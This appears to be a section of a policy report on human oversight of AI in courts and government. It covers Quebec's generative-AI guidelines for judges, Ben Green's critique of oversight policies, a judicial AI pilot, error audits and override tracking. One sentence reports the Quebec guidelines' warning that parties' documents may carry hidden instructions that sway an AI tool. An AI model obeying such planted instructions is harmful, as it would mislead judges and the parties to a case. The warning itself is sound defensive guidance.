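Courts usually write their own rules on AI, because judges could lose some independence if a ministry told them how to work. The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, published guidelines in 2024. Under these guidelines, AI cannot take over judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent generative AI output from binding a court. Brazil also bans some uses outright, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025, *JudgeGPT*).

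Many of these rules barely cover judges' staff, who may use AI on a draft before the judge sees it. The invented plaintiffs in Mississippi came from a clerk's draft. In a Canadian Lawyer survey of Canadian courts, only three said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI.

On 31 August 2026, Quebec's courts adopted unusually detailed guidelines for judges' use of generative AI. They had reason to act quickly because a newspaper had reported in March on a Quebec decision that cited non-existent case law (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). The chief judges wrote in the announcement that generative AI could not do the work of judging, even in part (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026).

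The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use generative AI to analyse law or evidence, assess credibility, choose the outcome or write the reasons. They may consider using it to correct or translate their own texts, other than draft judgments. They may also use it to arrange facts they have already identified into a timeline, find information in a given document, or write a purely descriptive summary. They must check everything against the source and keep confidential or identifiable information out of the tool. The guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that influence the tool's answers.

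The courts' hardest rule to apply is that a tool may help to report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant. A summary shorter than the testimony must leave something out, and choosing what to omit involves some decision about relevance, even when a tool does it. To check for omissions, the judge must go back to the notes, recording or transcript, which the courts acknowledge may cancel out the time saved.

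Quebec's judges can use a checklist to confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, didn't use its text as a starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. The checklist resembles one of the forcing functions that helped online workers reject wrong advice, but it is optional, and the guidelines themselves are only recommendations.

Courts have more power over other people's decisions. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reports that in April the court cancelled an arbitrator's award because cited authorities central to his reasoning did not exist. A party can therefore get a remedy for invented citations, but only if someone checks for them.

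### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automatic decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

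He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency facing objections to a flawed tool can answer that an official always has the last word. This makes the tool look acceptable, and nobody has to fix it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official who failed to override the tool. Quebec's judges have accepted a version of this responsibility, since their guidelines state that no error can be attributed to the tool.

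Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and decide whether to approve the system. If experiments showed that officials could not catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not use their review to justify adopting it.

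Green's first claim, about people's abilities, is strong as a general rule but has exceptions. Allegheny's hotline workers resisted many scores that were too low, and about a tenth of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied beat the algorithm. In Colorado, child-protection teams appeared to get better results by using the score as background than they would have by obeying it. A ban on human discretion, which Green doesn't propose, would have prevented these benefits. These cases show why an agency should test its own staff rather than assume they will fail.

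The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have adopted without such rules. It fits Robodebt and MiDAS poorly, because the agencies running them removed most human review and presented automation itself as the improvement. A firm requirement for review might have slowed those agencies down, even if the reviewers had missed many errors.

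### What human review is for

Other scholars reply that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, connects human review with individual justice, the idea that each person deserves a decision on the facts of their own case. An algorithm applies patterns from other people's cases and may have no way to consider a fact that sets a new case apart. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list further roles, such as protecting the dignity of those affected, giving reasons for the decision and taking responsibility for it. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role the person should play.

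Officials who review automated advice can serve different roles, and each role needs different arrangements. Someone who wants a hearing needs an official who will listen and can change the result. An appeal should go to an official who did not make the first decision. To hold officials responsible rather than just assign them blame, an agency must give them enough time and information to have decided otherwise.

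These replies justify keeping people involved, but they don't show that human involvement makes a tool safe. A claimant may value a respectful interview and still lose her benefits because of a wrong score. An agency that wants human review for the sake of dignity therefore needs some other way to control errors.

Green's alternative would require more evidence than some counties could produce. By the earlier estimate, a trial like Dane County's would need roughly 13,000 cases in each group to detect a fairly good result. A county with 2,000 cases a year could not meet that standard and would keep making decisions as it does now, which may be worse. It would be more practical to require a smaller test with known errors before adoption, followed by monitoring. The amount of evidence required could then depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

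### Trials before rollout

An agency can test a system and then reject it, as Amsterdam did with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the developers had worked hard to remove bias. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, new biases appeared and the model did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

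Quebec's Superior Court also ran a trial, but it mainly measured whether judges liked the tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants for about 14 weeks. The assistants helped with tasks such as editing, translation and finding articles of law, and the court configured them to refuse requests for draft judgments or legal opinions. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% said the assistants were useful without undermining their judgment, and 63% favoured offering them to all judges.

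The court did not measure the quality of decisions, and it dropped a planned control group because the project needed so much staff support. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but people influenced by advice often don't notice. The court also counted fewer than ten invented or inaccurate answers, which is reassuring only if judges recognised most of the answers that were wrong. Judges had to verify everything, yet only 47% agreed that the answers needed significant verification.

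The survey may not even measure satisfaction reliably. All seven judges with access throughout called the experience positive, compared with one of the six who lost access before the end. Those six may have been rating the loss of access more than the assistants themselves. The court could improve a second trial by giving judges old files, planting errors in some of the assistants' answers and comparing the judges' work with that of judges without the assistants.

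### Auditing samples of decisions

The US food benefits programme, SNAP, checks decisions even when nobody has complained. Each month, states draw random samples of households that receive benefits and of households they have refused or cut off. Reviewers work through each case again, and federal staff recheck some of them. For the 2024 financial year, the programme estimated that 10.93% of payments by value were errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Officials make these decisions with varying amounts of automation, so the figure does not measure automation bias, but the same method could be used to measure it.

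SNAP also shows why auditors need independence. States can face financial penalties for high error rates, and some found ways to make their results look better. The federal government published no national error rate for 2015 because it found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies.

### Tracking whether overrides were right

The US federal probation service has checked its officers' overrides against later arrests. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that officers changed about one risk rating in ten, nearly always to a higher level. The people they moved up were generally rearrested at rates closer to those of their original level, so most of these overrides seem to have made the ratings less accurate. Alternatively, closer supervision may have prevented some crimes. To test this,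 the service would have to supervise some of these people at their original level.

An agency can learn more by auditing both the advice that officials followed and the advice they overrode than by auditing overrides alone. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency's system makes 10,000 recommendations in a year to pay or stop a claim. Officials follow 9,000 and override 1,000. The agency draws 200 cases at random from each group, removes the recommendation and the official's decision from the files, and has experienced reviewers decide the claims again.

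| Invented numbers | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in the year | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Files audited | 200 | 200 |
| Recommendation was right | 188 | 110 |
| Recommendation was wrong | 12 | 90 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations in the year | 540 | 450 |

Scaling each sample up to the full year gives 540 + 450 = 990 errors by the system, so it was right 90.1% of the time. Officials caught 450 of those errors, which makes *b* about 45%. Simply adding the two samples together would overstate the system's error rate at 25.5% (102 of 400 cases), because overrides make up a far larger share of the audit than of the real caseload.

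They also overrode 550 correct recommendations. Their decisions were correct in 8,460 + 450 = 8,910 cases, or 89.1%, slightly fewer than if they had followed every recommendation. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, because the true share of overrides that were right could be from about 38% to 52%. The estimate of 540 missed errors is also rough, with a plausible range of about 310 to 920.

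The reasons for the overrides are more useful. Suppose officials cited a document the system had not seen, such as a new payslip, in 60 of the audited overrides, and 48 of those were right. In the other 140, they cited only their general impression, and 42 were right. If the agency allowed overrides only with a document, and officials otherwise behaved as before, they would make about 9,190 correct decisions, 280 more than now and 180 more than the system alone.

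Some officials might respond by attaching irrelevant documents, so the agency would have to repeat the audit. It would also need to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. At 45 minutes per file, the audit would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one reviewer's time.

### Caseloads and feedback from appeals

Officials with ordinary caseloads cannot carry out some review duties. An official who handles 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If a full check takes 20 minutes, a rule that requires one for every file can only lead to false records. New Jersey agreed to limit caseloads when it settled a federal lawsuit over its child-protection system. Investigators were to have no more than 12 open cases and eight new ones a month, and a court-appointed monitor reported that most met these limits. The monitor did not test whether the limits improved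 investigators' use of automated advice, so that benefit remains a prediction of the attention theory.

Officials also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The US Social Security Administration gives judges in disability cases a tool called "How MI Doing?", which shows how often its Appeals Council has returned their decisions and why. Because successful claimants rarely appeal, the Council also began reviewing a random sample of decisions in claimants' favour. In 2011 it took action on about 22% of those it reviewed. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) credits the wider programme of data analysis with making decisions more consistent. Ray helped lead that work. The agency also made other changes in the same years, so the paper can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

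### Power to stop a system

When staff override a recommendation, they correct only that case, even if the same fault affects thousands of others. Colleen Taylor saw what was wrong with Robodebt but could only tell her managers, who carried on with it. An agency could instead suspend a system automatically once staff have filed a certain number of similar reports, and keep it suspended until someone outside the responsible team has investigated. If that number were too low, staff who dislike a system could shut it down over its ordinary errors.

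The Quebec trial is a small example of a pause that worked. Shortly before the planned launch, an update to the underlying language model changed how the assistants behaved, so the Superior Court of Québec postponed the launch by several weeks and retested them all. It later suspended some of the assistants to fix faults. This added a lot of work for the project team, and the court had no AI specialists. But the judges could work without the assistants, as they had before. An agency that has cut its staff after automating may have nobody to take over the work, so agencies need to keep enough trained people to make a pause possible.
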